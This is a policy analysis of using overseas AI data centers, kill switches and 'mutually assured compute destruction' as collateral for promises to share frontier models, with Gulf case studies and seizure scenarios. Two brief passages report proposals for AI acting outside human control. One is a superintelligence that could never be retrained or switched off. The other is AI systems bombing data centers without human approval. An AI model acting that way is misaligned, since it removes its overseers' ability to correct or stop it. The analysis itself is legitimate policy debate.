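In return for advanced American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers built under Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, The Straits Times reported. Part of the break with China came earlier, when G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, according to The Next Web. Microsoft also got a seat on G42's board and the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

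G42 later agreed to let American officials watch how customers use its chips. According to the UAE Embassy, a pilot system called the Common Operating Picture tracks the work done on a cluster and checks in real time that only authorised customers are using it. As described, the system serves only to reassure the Americans. A similar system could support a sharing promise if it also let the host state check how much computing time it was getting on the leader's newest models.

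The announced terms cover chips, data centers, investment and security, but contain no American promise of lasting access to AI models. Permission to buy chips is an administrative decision that the US government can change, and G42's permission expires automatically unless officials extend it. Just Security noted in an early analysis that the United States could withdraw or limit licences if it thought a Gulf state had violated the terms.

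The nearest things to a sharing promise come from OpenAI. In 2025, it announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. In November 2026, it signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to bring its models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE, according to Stanciuc. Both are commercial arrangements, and the second has a fixed term. They bind OpenAI but not the US government, which ordered the June 2026 cutoff of foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. A similar order could presumably stop OpenAI from supplying the UAE, whatever its contract required.

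The Gulf deals offer some evidence on whether a leader will tolerate being exposed at all, but they can't show whether collateral makes a leader keep a promise to share. American officials accepted some exposure, but they insisted on monitoring and kept the permissions for Emirati companies short. A leader that was deliberately giving others power over it would have to do nearly the opposite.

Many in Washington would resist giving host states leverage over the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, host states could gain influence over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings lists this leverage as a risk to be managed, but someone designing a pledge would want it. Just Security mentions that if Gulf states decide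 the United States isn't keeping its side of the bargain, they could use their leverage by freezing payments, turning back to China or even trying to seize the chips.

### Emirati money in America

The UAE has also placed a great deal within the leader's reach. In March 2025, during a visit by Sheikh Tahnoun, it pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. The pledge helped its case for buying chips, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) lists data centers, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals among the investments. The UAE also backs GlobalFoundries, which makes chips in New York and Vermont for the American military.

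Some of the new money is tied directly to the campus. When Washington upgraded the UAE's export status in July 2026, the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

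These investments could work as a counter-pledge, though neither government calls them one. If the UAE seized American compute, the United States could freeze or confiscate Emirati assets. Stargate UAE would cost about $37.9 billion to build, less than 3% of the $1.4 trillion in promised investments. Even if the site were worth its full cost to the UAE, the United States could cancel out the gain from a seizure by taking a small fraction of those investments.

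The $1.4 trillion is a pledge of future spending, so not all of it is available to confiscate. However, existing Emirati direct investment in the United States is worth over $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register, which would be more than enough. Confiscation would hurt the United States by alarming other foreign investors, and it might damage American companies that share the projects, but the UAE would still have to take the possibility seriously.

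A counter-pledge helps only if the host state would otherwise grab the chips without cause. G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE already, so the UAE has limited reason to do that, and Emirati investments in America would mostly discourage it from acting after a real breach. If G42 pays for the chips in Abu Dhabi while Emirati funds match the spending in America, Emirati money finances both the pledge and the counter-pledge, and the leader's side would have little of its own property at stake.

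The investments may still give the UAE a share of the benefits in another way. A fund that owns part of OpenAI would be entitled to part of any profits OpenAI distributed, without a separate promise to share. The United States would have to interfere with the fund's property to deprive it of that income, which is more conspicuous than declining to offer access to a new model. However, shares don't guarantee access to the models, and Kenya doesn't have a sovereign wealth fund that can buy a large stake in OpenAI.

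### Attack by a third party

In February 2026, American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran started a war, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted the power supply, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

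In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The UAE depends on American protection, which also affects how much it could risk antagonising Washington.

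Neither the United States nor the host states had touched the Amazon facilities to punish anyone for breaking a promise, and the facilities were not pledges. But Iran's attack shows that a third party can destroy a pledge while both sides are behaving well. The earlier condition for the leader to keep its promise was (p − q) × L > B, where q is the chance that the host state takes the site without cause. Now let t be the chance that an outsider destroys the site before the host state has a reason to act. The leader suffers that loss whether or not it keeps its promise, so only the remaining chance, 1 − t, gives it a reason to behave. The condition becomes

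(1 − t) × (p − q) × L > B.

If B is 40, L is 100, p is 0.5 and q is 0, the left side is 50 without any outside threat. If t is 0.25, the left side drops to 37.5 and the promise fails. Even a 5% annual risk would make the promise fail within five years, because the chance of destruction would by then have passed 20%.

The sites that would make the best pledges may also face the greatest threat of attack. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The more important a data center's work is to the leader, the more leverage the host state has, and the more reason the leader's enemies have to attack it. A leader that wanted to bring its compute home could also use an attack as an excuse.

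Ownership determines who pays for the damage. If Iran destroyed the chips at Stargate UAE, G42 would probably lose the hardware and OpenAI the use of it. The UAE could lose a multibillion-dollar asset because of a war between its main ally and a neighbour. A host state that owns the collateral therefore bears much of the risk of an attack, as well as the cost of building the site.

Emirati officials began to reconsider their plans soon after the first attacks. In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the design of the 5-gigawatt campus, The Straits Times reported. It would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering putting some of the centers underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The plans also included interceptors for drones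 and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

Two of the people said the first phase would go ahead largely as planned, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to settling on a new plan or how the plan would affect costs and timing. G42 did not deny the reported changes, and told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review".

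If the pledged compute were spread across many sites, an attacker would have to hit all of them to destroy it, so t would fall. The host state could also cut off one site at a time, which fits the idea of small, repeated punishments. But scattered data centers would be better suited to inference than to training. The leader could move inference elsewhere more easily than training, and losing any one site would hurt the leader less.

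Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defences would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones, or protect the power supply outside the site. It also points out that no agreement with the host state can guarantee a data center's physical safety. An agreement can specify when the host may shut the site, but Iran would not be a party to it.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans are similar but less advanced in some respects. According to Just Security, the 2025 deals reportedly gave it access to about 1 gigawatt of AI compute, starting with an order of 18,000 Nvidia chips, as part of a $600 billion agreement with the United States. Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, then received the November 2025 licence for up to 35,000 GB300s. The July 2026 upgrade applied only to the UAE.

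Humain now plans more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule despite the war. In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية). At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost about $228 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for around 66 megawatts. The licensed chips would need about the same power, so the licenses and the initial funding would each cover roughly 1% of what Humain plans. Like G42, Humain would buy the chips itself, so an American company that rented them would again lose only their use.

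## Who has proposed putting AI compute abroad as a guarantee?

The Gulf deals left American compute within a foreign state's reach as a side effect of business. During 2026, several writers on AI policy proposed doing something similar on purpose. Four of their designs are detailed enough to compare. None has been put into practice, and they are meant to guarantee different promises.

| Design | Promise | Where the compute would be | Who could stop it | Trigger |
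|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | No single country takes over jointly built AI | Half in the US, half in other founding states | Leaders of all founding states | The US takes control of the project |
| Allied kill switches | Allies keep access to the best US models | In the US | Allied governments | The US withdraws access |
| Compute for access | Customers in the host state can buy what Americans can buy | In the host state | The host state, through the power supply | The AI company breaks its contract |
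| Plan A | The US and China both slow down | US compute in Mongolia, Chinese compute in Canada | The rival | The rival detects cheating |

### A joint project with a switch for every founder

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States and its allies develop advanced AI together. Their organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

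The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would stop training frontier models outside the project without its approval. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.

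Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centers. MacAskill intends the switches to protect against the United States, which might take full control of the data centers once AGI exists. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders. Decrypting the weights would take six founders, so even if the United States occupied every data center, it would need five others to start the model. This protection may fail if the model is already running when American troops arrive, because a model has to be decrypted to run.

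The switches put all of the project's compute at risk, including the half on American soil. But American engineers could look for a switch in Texas and disconnect it before the breach, whereas a site in Japan also has Japanese police nearby. (Whether half is a large enough share depends on how fast the United States could rebuild, which a later section covers.)

Giving every founder a switch makes both rightful and wrongful shutdowns more likely. Suppose each of the eight other founders has a 2% chance of using its switch without cause, through panic, error or blackmail. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 15%, which was enough to make the promise fail in the earlier example. But if each also has a 30% chance of acting after a real breach, the chance that at least one acts is 94%. The arrangement then works, because (0.94 − 0.15) × 100 is 79, well above the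 40 that the leader gains by cheating. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because Washington would put pressure on all eight at once and their decisions wouldn't be independent.

The draft treaty attached to the plan requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including enforcement, so the United States could use its 52% to block enforcement against itself. The kill switches would avoid this problem only if a founder could use one without a vote, and the draft treaty doesn't mention the switches.

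Countries outside the project that didn't train frontier models themselves would get cheap but restricted access to its models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Together they would also own 10% of the shares, half divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Kenya would own roughly 0.06% of the project. Kenya would have no kill switch and would have to rely on one of the founders to act for it.

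MacAskill thinks the United States might agree because it would share the costs, secure its supply of chips and still control most decisions. If that weren't enough, the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. He thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders come to expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do AI research and improve very quickly, but that they probably won't. He calls the details "almost certainly off-base" and doesn't currently plan to take the idea further.

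### Kill switches on American sites

Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, wants US allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to have AI companies build secure data centers on their soil in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Much later, once governments have recognised what very advanced AI could do, he thinks the allies should also demand kill switches on data centers in the United States. The allies would keep supplying chips, and the United States would keep supplying access to models. If the United States stopped, the allies could destroy its data centers. Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes detailed plans and forecasts about AI. He also mentions a variant in which the United States puts its data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

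Davidson's switches protect almost exactly the sharing promise described at the start, without requiring the compute to leave the country. Collateral needs to be within the holder's reach, and putting it abroad is only one way to do that. If every new American site had a switch, the pledged share of compute would also not shrink as the United States built more. By Epoch AI's figures, the American AI data centers expected by late 2027 would cost between $760 billion and $1.14 trillion, far more than any site in the Gulf.

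It is unclear whether the allies would ever use such a switch. The data centers would be a pure hostage, so the allies would gain little by destroying them, and the United States might treat the destruction of a trillion dollars' worth of property as an act of war. The threat is also useless against small breaches. If Britain got new models three months late, nobody would expect it to destroy data centers in Texas. A switch that only paused the chips would be more believable, like the short power cuts discussed earlier.

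Besides the switches, Davidson recommends that the allies invest in AI companies once they go public, adopt AI so widely that a cutoff would cost the companies a lot of revenue, and build a relationship with China as an alternative. If all of this fails, he wants the allies to insist that American superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) be designed to refuse to attack them. But he admits that this would bind the United States only if it could never retrain the AI or switch it off. That might seem insane to Americans and would be very hard to verify.

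### Guaranteed access in exchange for electricity

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests in *Cut Off* that US allies offer AI companies cheap electricity, or simply enough of it, for new data centers. In return, the companies would sign contracts guaranteeing access to their frontier models. If a company broke its contract, its data center would lose power. The proposal relies on the companies' existing need for computing capacity. They don't have enough chips to serve all their customers, and Anthropic was so short of them in spring 2026 that it turned to its rival xAI for capacity.

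That would idle about $38 billion of equipment at a one-gigawatt site. But the penalty is large only if the AI company has paid for the site, not if it rents the chips, as OpenAI probably does at Stargate UAE.

Leicht described the terms more fully in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose podcast covers AI policy. Under his proposal, customers in the host state should get at least the same access as American commercial customers. When a company released a new model for sale in the United States, it would also sell it in every country with a data center for that company. In exchange, the host would have to build quickly, and Leicht's benchmark for a large data center is 18 to 24 months. He thinks a country that could deliver about a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal.

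He would negotiate with the companies instead of the US government, because Washington tends to bring unrelated disputes into technology deals. His example is the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, which ran into trouble when American negotiators raised food safety standards. The companies aren't entirely reliable partners either, since OpenAI then went back on its part of the planned data center construction, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

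If the US government orders the cutoff, a host whose contract is with a company would be punishing a company that wanted to keep its word. Leicht expects this to put pressure on the government, because companies with billions invested abroad would lobby for an exemption. That could work when officials care mainly about commerce, but they might give little weight to the companies' losses when they are worried about national security.

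The interviewer, Tom Reed, raised this objection using the June order against Anthropic, which was then a few days old. Leicht replied that the case was a "red herring", because Americans had lost access to Fable 5 too, so nobody had violated parity. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. If the company had been able to separate out its foreign users, the order would have created the inequality that Leicht's contracts are meant to prevent.

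Leicht treats his contracts mainly as insurance against a United States that keeps AI for its own economy, and he doesn't claim they would survive a security emergency. For access to models that only governments or selected companies may use, he thinks allies would mostly have to meet American security standards, with the data centers as an extra incentive. In *Import Imperatives*, he also argues that a country can avoid overcharging by keeping several suppliers, but that it is harder to stop a supplier from throttling access, because the supplier can blame a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. No country can completely rule out being cut off, although Leicht thinks a cutoff would damage the supplier's credibility and revenue for a long time.

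When Reed asked whether any country had already got guaranteed access in return for hosting data centers, Leicht said that the UAE had struggled and "couldn't ask for much". Persuading Washington to let it import the chips at all was already contentious. This suggests that a host's leverage depends on more than land, money and electricity. The UAE has plenty of all three but had to use its bargaining power to get chips. An ally that Washington trusted with chips could use its bargaining power to ask for guaranteed access instead.

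Norway should be in that position, and according to Leicht its Stargate project had the beginnings of such a deal. But the parties negotiated it before guaranteed access seemed urgent. OpenAI later withdrew from part of the project, which Microsoft took over. At the time of the interview, Leicht knew of no data center deal that guaranteed equal access.

### Compute within a rival's reach

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is much longer than the other three designs. It sets out Plan A, a year-by-year account of how governments should handle AI up to 2040, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A is meant to secure what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown" by two rivals, the United States and China. It does not secure a promise to share, but it contains the most developed scheme for deliberately making compute vulnerable.

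Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how the slowdown would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones, of which the AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5%. All these chips would go into licensed data centers that auditors from both countries could inspect. The two governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and waiting until around 2040 to build superintelligence.

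To discourage cheating, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would run only while receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected a breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centers, and the United States could do the same to China's. The AI Futures Project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*. The name resembles *mutual assured AI malfunction*, an earlier idea in which states use cyberattacks or strikes on data centers to sabotage a rival's attempt at AI dominance, without any agreement between them.

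The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against the Chinese army, but it could destroy the chips before leaving, so China would gain little by trying to steal them. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the remote locations are supposed to allow "bloodless" destruction, whereas an attack on data centers in the United States or China might start a world war. Each country would also keep a reserve of compute in "cold storage", roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal, to fall back on if the deal collapsed.

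Under the plan, other countries would get data centers on their territory, access to AI and part of the wealth it creates in return for following the rules. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because those countries couldn't do much with AI on their own. They would be observers without real votes. If the United States and China later decided to keep the wealth, the compute in Mongolia and Canada wouldn't help Kenya. Each superpower would hold the other's compute as collateral, but neither would have a reason to use that leverage on Kenya's behalf.

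The "continue" messages could be useful in a sharing agreement, however. With an ordinary kill switch, somebody has to decide to act. With these messages, the chips stop unless somebody decides to let them go on, so an ally that had lost its access could simply do nothing. It could also start sending messages again when access returned, which allows small punishments without a police raid. The risk is that a technical fault or a lost key would stop the chips when the leader had done nothing wrong. (The same method would let the leader stop chips in a host state, as a later section explains.)

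The choice of location is harder to copy. Mongolia is suitable because a hostile army is nearby, and the host doesn't have to do anything. The other designs depend on friendly states, which would have to act against their most powerful ally. Putting American compute within China's reach would make punishment more believable, but if Washington let Japan down, China would have no reason to attack and might well prefer to see the alliance break up.

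In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman (not the economist who wrote about hostages) complains that Plan A treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient geography instead of sovereign states. He expects host governments to bargain over access to technology, security guarantees and a share of the profits. They would presumably demand a lot, because the data centers they hosted would be targets for a foreign army.

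According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan's authors gave it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it before he discussed the plan with Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

### Dry tinder

Plan A slows software progress but lets compute grow very fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to people who stop a fire outside their city and then build large wooden structures to study it, so that if the fire does get in, it will spread faster than before.

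Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Companies would also have published research on methods that the agreement banned, and a cheating government could start using the methods immediately.

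The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address this danger, but Forethought doubts that it would work in time. If China took several days to notice a breach, the United States might already have copied its new models to a safe place, disabled the shutdown mechanism on its chips, and flown in troops to protect them. Forethought suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centers.

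Forethought worries most that a government might choose not to carry out the threat. As in nuclear deterrence, China would hesitate to destroy American data centers because the United States would then destroy China's. If China discovered that the United States was cheating, it could either accept the loss of both countries' data centers or keep its own and join the race. Carrying out the threat wouldn't help China catch up, because it would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. In Plan A, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. In cold storage, their shares are 8% and 80%.

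The United States could quickly replace its data centers if its chip factories and robots survived, so Plan A puts those within the rival's reach too. Carrying out the threat would then mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to this. One remedy it considers is having reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically after a breach, without human approval.

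Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite policy, which is to stop building chips and data centers and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add compute later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, but would find it very hard to destroy compute that people had come to depend on. However, secret projects can copy software more easily than they can obtain chips, and AI systems that need less compute may be harder to monitor. Forethought isn't sure which route is safer. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project plan, one commenter listed about five alternatives they considered competitive with the published plan, including a version that restricts compute.

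The objection applies to the other designs too, though less strongly. MacAskill's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he thinks a project far ahead of its competitors could pause without being overtaken. But if the United States broke the agreement and disabled the switches, it would have much more compute than if it had never joined. In the earlier inequality, compute built under the agreement can increase both B, the gain from a breach, and L, the loss if the host acts.

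### Who decides that someone has cheated?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of Plan A, argues that the plan is incomplete because it explains in detail how the United States and China could destroy each other's compute but gives no procedure for deciding what the rules forbid. In one episode from the plan, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after their release. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that a government would sign an agreement that exposed much of its economy to a rival and left disputes to be settled this way.

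One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that even without one, openness about research combined with mutually assured compute destruction would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that governments might use the power to destroy compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might gain by destroying everyone's chips if its economy came to depend on them less than America's. Radar can show whether nuclear missiles are on their way, but there is no such signal for a dangerous AI project, and the experts who would have to identify one often disagree.

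A sharing promise has an advantage here, because a complete cutoff is obvious. If the United States stopped supplying its models to Japan, Japanese users would notice within minutes, without anyone inspecting a training run. Partial breaches are harder to detect. Leicht's standard of parity with the American market helps, because a host state can compare what its companies can buy with what is on sale in the United States. But it can't do this for models that an AI company uses only internally or supplies only to the American government.

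## Could a host government seize or shut down the data center, and would it?

A host government that knows the leader has broken its promise can almost always shut down the data center, because it controls the roads, the grid and the police. Seizing the site and keeping it running for its own use is much harder. A government that can do either may still decide not to, because the leader can retaliate.

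### What the host can do

*AI Data Center Buildout*, a note for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, argues that the host government gains bargaining power over time. The company can go elsewhere while governments are competing for its project, but once it has paid for the land, substation, cooling and chips, it can't move the campus and still depends on the state for permits, power, water and tax treatment.

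| Step | How fast it works | Can the host undo it? | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter permits or higher taxes | Months to years | Yes | A little revenue |
| Court or government order to the operator | Days to weeks | Yes | Use of some compute, if the operator obeys |
| Cutting power or network links | Minutes to days | Yes | Spare electricity, but no compute |
| Taking over the site | Hours to enter, perhaps months to run | Partly, as the owner may never trust the host again | Whatever compute it can keep running |
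| Removing the chips | Weeks | Hardly | Hardware to use elsewhere or sell |

Of the host's options, permits and taxes would hurt the leader least. Ireland stopped new data center connections to Dublin's grid in 2021, and Singapore stopped new construction in 2019, but neither measure affected sites already running. Governments do sometimes worsen the terms for existing projects, as Italy did in 2013 and 2014 when it cut guaranteed payments to operating solar installations by 17 to 25%. A host might similarly add a surcharge to a data center's electricity. A surcharge of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost a one-gigawatt site running all year about $440 million, a little over 1% of what it cost to build. Foreign owners might claim compensation under an investment treaty, but tribunals usually award money and leave the measure in place.

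The host could gain much more by giving the operator orders than by seizing or shutting down the data center, because the engineers who know the site would keep working. For example, the host could order the operator to reserve half the chips for local users until the leader restored access. But the operator may have reasons to refuse.

The host government can cut the power without anyone's consent, but this may not stop the site at once. Diesel generators take over when the grid fails, so the police might also have to block fuel deliveries. Cutting the data cables would stop inference immediately, because no requests could reach the models. A training run could continue, since its chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the site, but the leader couldn't send the finished model home over the network.

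If the host removed the chips, it would have trouble using them elsewhere. The first phase of Stargate UAE would need somewhat fewer than 2,000 racks at over 100 kilowatts each. An ordinary data center couldn't power or cool them, so the host would need a second AI data center with empty space. Removing the chips makes sense mainly if the host expects to lose the building or can find a buyer willing to risk American sanctions.

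### Whose orders the operator obeys

International law gives two governments a claim over a foreign-run data center. The host country can regulate what happens on its soil (the *territorial principle*), and the operator's home country can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are (the *nationality principle*). If an American company runs a site in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could order it to keep serving Emirati customers while Washington orders it to stop.

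The UAE could arrest the local managers, but the parent company would probably obey Washington, which could fine it, prosecute its executives and threaten a much larger part of its business. The UAE could then cut the power. Either government can therefore stop the site alone, but both must consent for it to run normally. This makes the data center less useful to the UAE as collateral it could seize and run than as a hostage it could threaten to shut down.

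Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often this conflict could arise. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries, using the AI search tool Perplexity, Google and industry databases, and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with $360 billion in recorded investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. Since few projects published their number of chips, they used investment as a rough measure of compute.

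American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American-operated share of investment was 56%. Projects run by the host country's own companies accounted for 11% of all investment and 19% of investment in AI projects. Many host states would therefore have no local company that already knew how to run the site after a takeover.

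The largest gap in the data is that 36% of the investment had no identified operator. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. Richardson and colleagues calculate an American share of about 75% among projects with a known operator. The sample relies on public reports and probably misses a lot in China. The standard search prompt also included "sovereign compute projects", which may have favored government-backed projects over commercial ones.

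Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals. Stargate UAE alone, at about $37.9 billion, would add a tenth to the total. The operator's nationality is also not enough to establish who controls that site, because G42 probably owns the chips while OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run them. Richardson and colleagues warn that a legal claim over a data center does not guarantee control of it, which depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

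### Digital embassies

Some host states have agreed to give up most of the options in the table for *digital embassies*. A digital embassy is a data center, or part of one, where a foreign government's data stays under that government's laws. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed the first digital embassy treaty in 2017, with Luxembourg, to keep copies of essential state records abroad. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026).

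The Estonian treaty appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. The treaty makes the premises "exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". Luxembourg's police and soldiers may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and Luxembourg may not restrict the site's communications. Either country can end the treaty, but only with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand the equipment over to Estonia.

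The terms on which Luxembourg hosts Estonia's records suit Estonia, which wants the records to survive a disaster. Applied to a data center pledged as collateral, the same terms would forbid the host government to give the operator orders, cut the cables, enter the building or take the chips. Luxembourg must also provide the premises in full working condition, which presumably rules out cutting the power.

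Police could still force their way into a data center that has immunity, but the raid would openly breach a treaty, so the host would have more to lose from it. Immunity protects the leader whether or not it keeps its promise. In the earlier condition, (p − q) × L > B, suppose immunity reduces the chance of a wrongful seizure, q, from 0.15 to 0, and the chance of action after the leader breaks its promise, p, from 0.5 to 0.1. With L at 100, the left side falls from 35 to 10, so the leader has less reason to keep its promise.

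Saudi Arabia has considered offering something similar to AI companies. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, describes three kinds of site. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that a "private hub" would serve only a foreign government, while an operator could use an "extended hub" for itself and its customers. Both would need an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state, whose law would apply. In a "virtual hub", a provider based in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country and might not need such an agreement.

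Saudi Arabia's draft law has not been enacted, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. It would let the Council of Ministers end any agreement on grounds of national security or sovereignty, and the site's privileges would then last for an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the kind of hub (Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*). Luxembourg lacks this power. Four months is much shorter than Luxembourg's two years, but still long enough for a leader to move its most important work elsewhere.

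### The aircraft that Russia kept

A host that seizes a data center has to run it without the manufacturer's help. Russia faced this problem with leased airliners in 2022. Foreign leasing companies owned more than two fifths of the Airbus and Boeing jets that Russian airlines flew. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Western sanctions forced these companies to end the leases, and they demanded their aircraft back. Russia put the jets on its national register and refused to let them leave. *Seized but Not Lost*, by the credit rating agency KBRA, values the aircraft Russia kept at about $10 billion.

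The whole process took about two weeks. London's High Court later found that the Russian government had been detaining the aircraft since 5 March, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, and that the owners lost them on 10 March, when Russia banned aircraft exports. That case alone covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for over $4.5 billion, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025).

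Keeping the aircraft was easy because they were already in Russia, with Russian crews. Maintaining them was supposed to be impossible. Some experts gave the country's commercial aviation two weeks, but it was still operating nine months into the war, as DW's *Sanctions* (2022) reported. The research firm Cirium counted 467 Airbus and Boeing jets in service after a year, compared with 544 before, a fall of 14%, as Philip reported in *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* (2023). (These figures include jets that Russian companies owned.)

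The airlines stripped some aircraft to repair others and bought parts through third countries. By the summer of 2026, about 93 of 322 aircraft (29%) in a sample by the Russian newspaper Kommersant were out of service, according to Jetsetter Guide's *Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet*. In a normal summer, around 10% would be in maintenance, according to CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026). The charter airline Azur Air could fly only 6 of its 23 aircraft after inspectors found serious engine problems. Even so, Russia had got more than four years of use out of aircraft that many people expected it to lose almost immediately.

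The owners also did better than one might expect. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, had recovered about $3 billion by the end of 2025, according to its results in Stockwatch (2026). This was more than it had initially set aside for the loss (Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss*). Some of its recoveries came from settlements on the Russian side, such as the $28 million that a Russian airline and its insurer paid over two aircraft in the first half of 2026 (The Currency's *From Russia with love*).

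Western insurers took on much of the loss. In June 2025 the High Court awarded AerCap just over $1 billion from its war-risk insurers, about half of what it had sought under a broader policy. Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026) reported that the insurers won permission to appeal in March 2026. According to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*, one issue is whether the owners had totally lost the aircraft.

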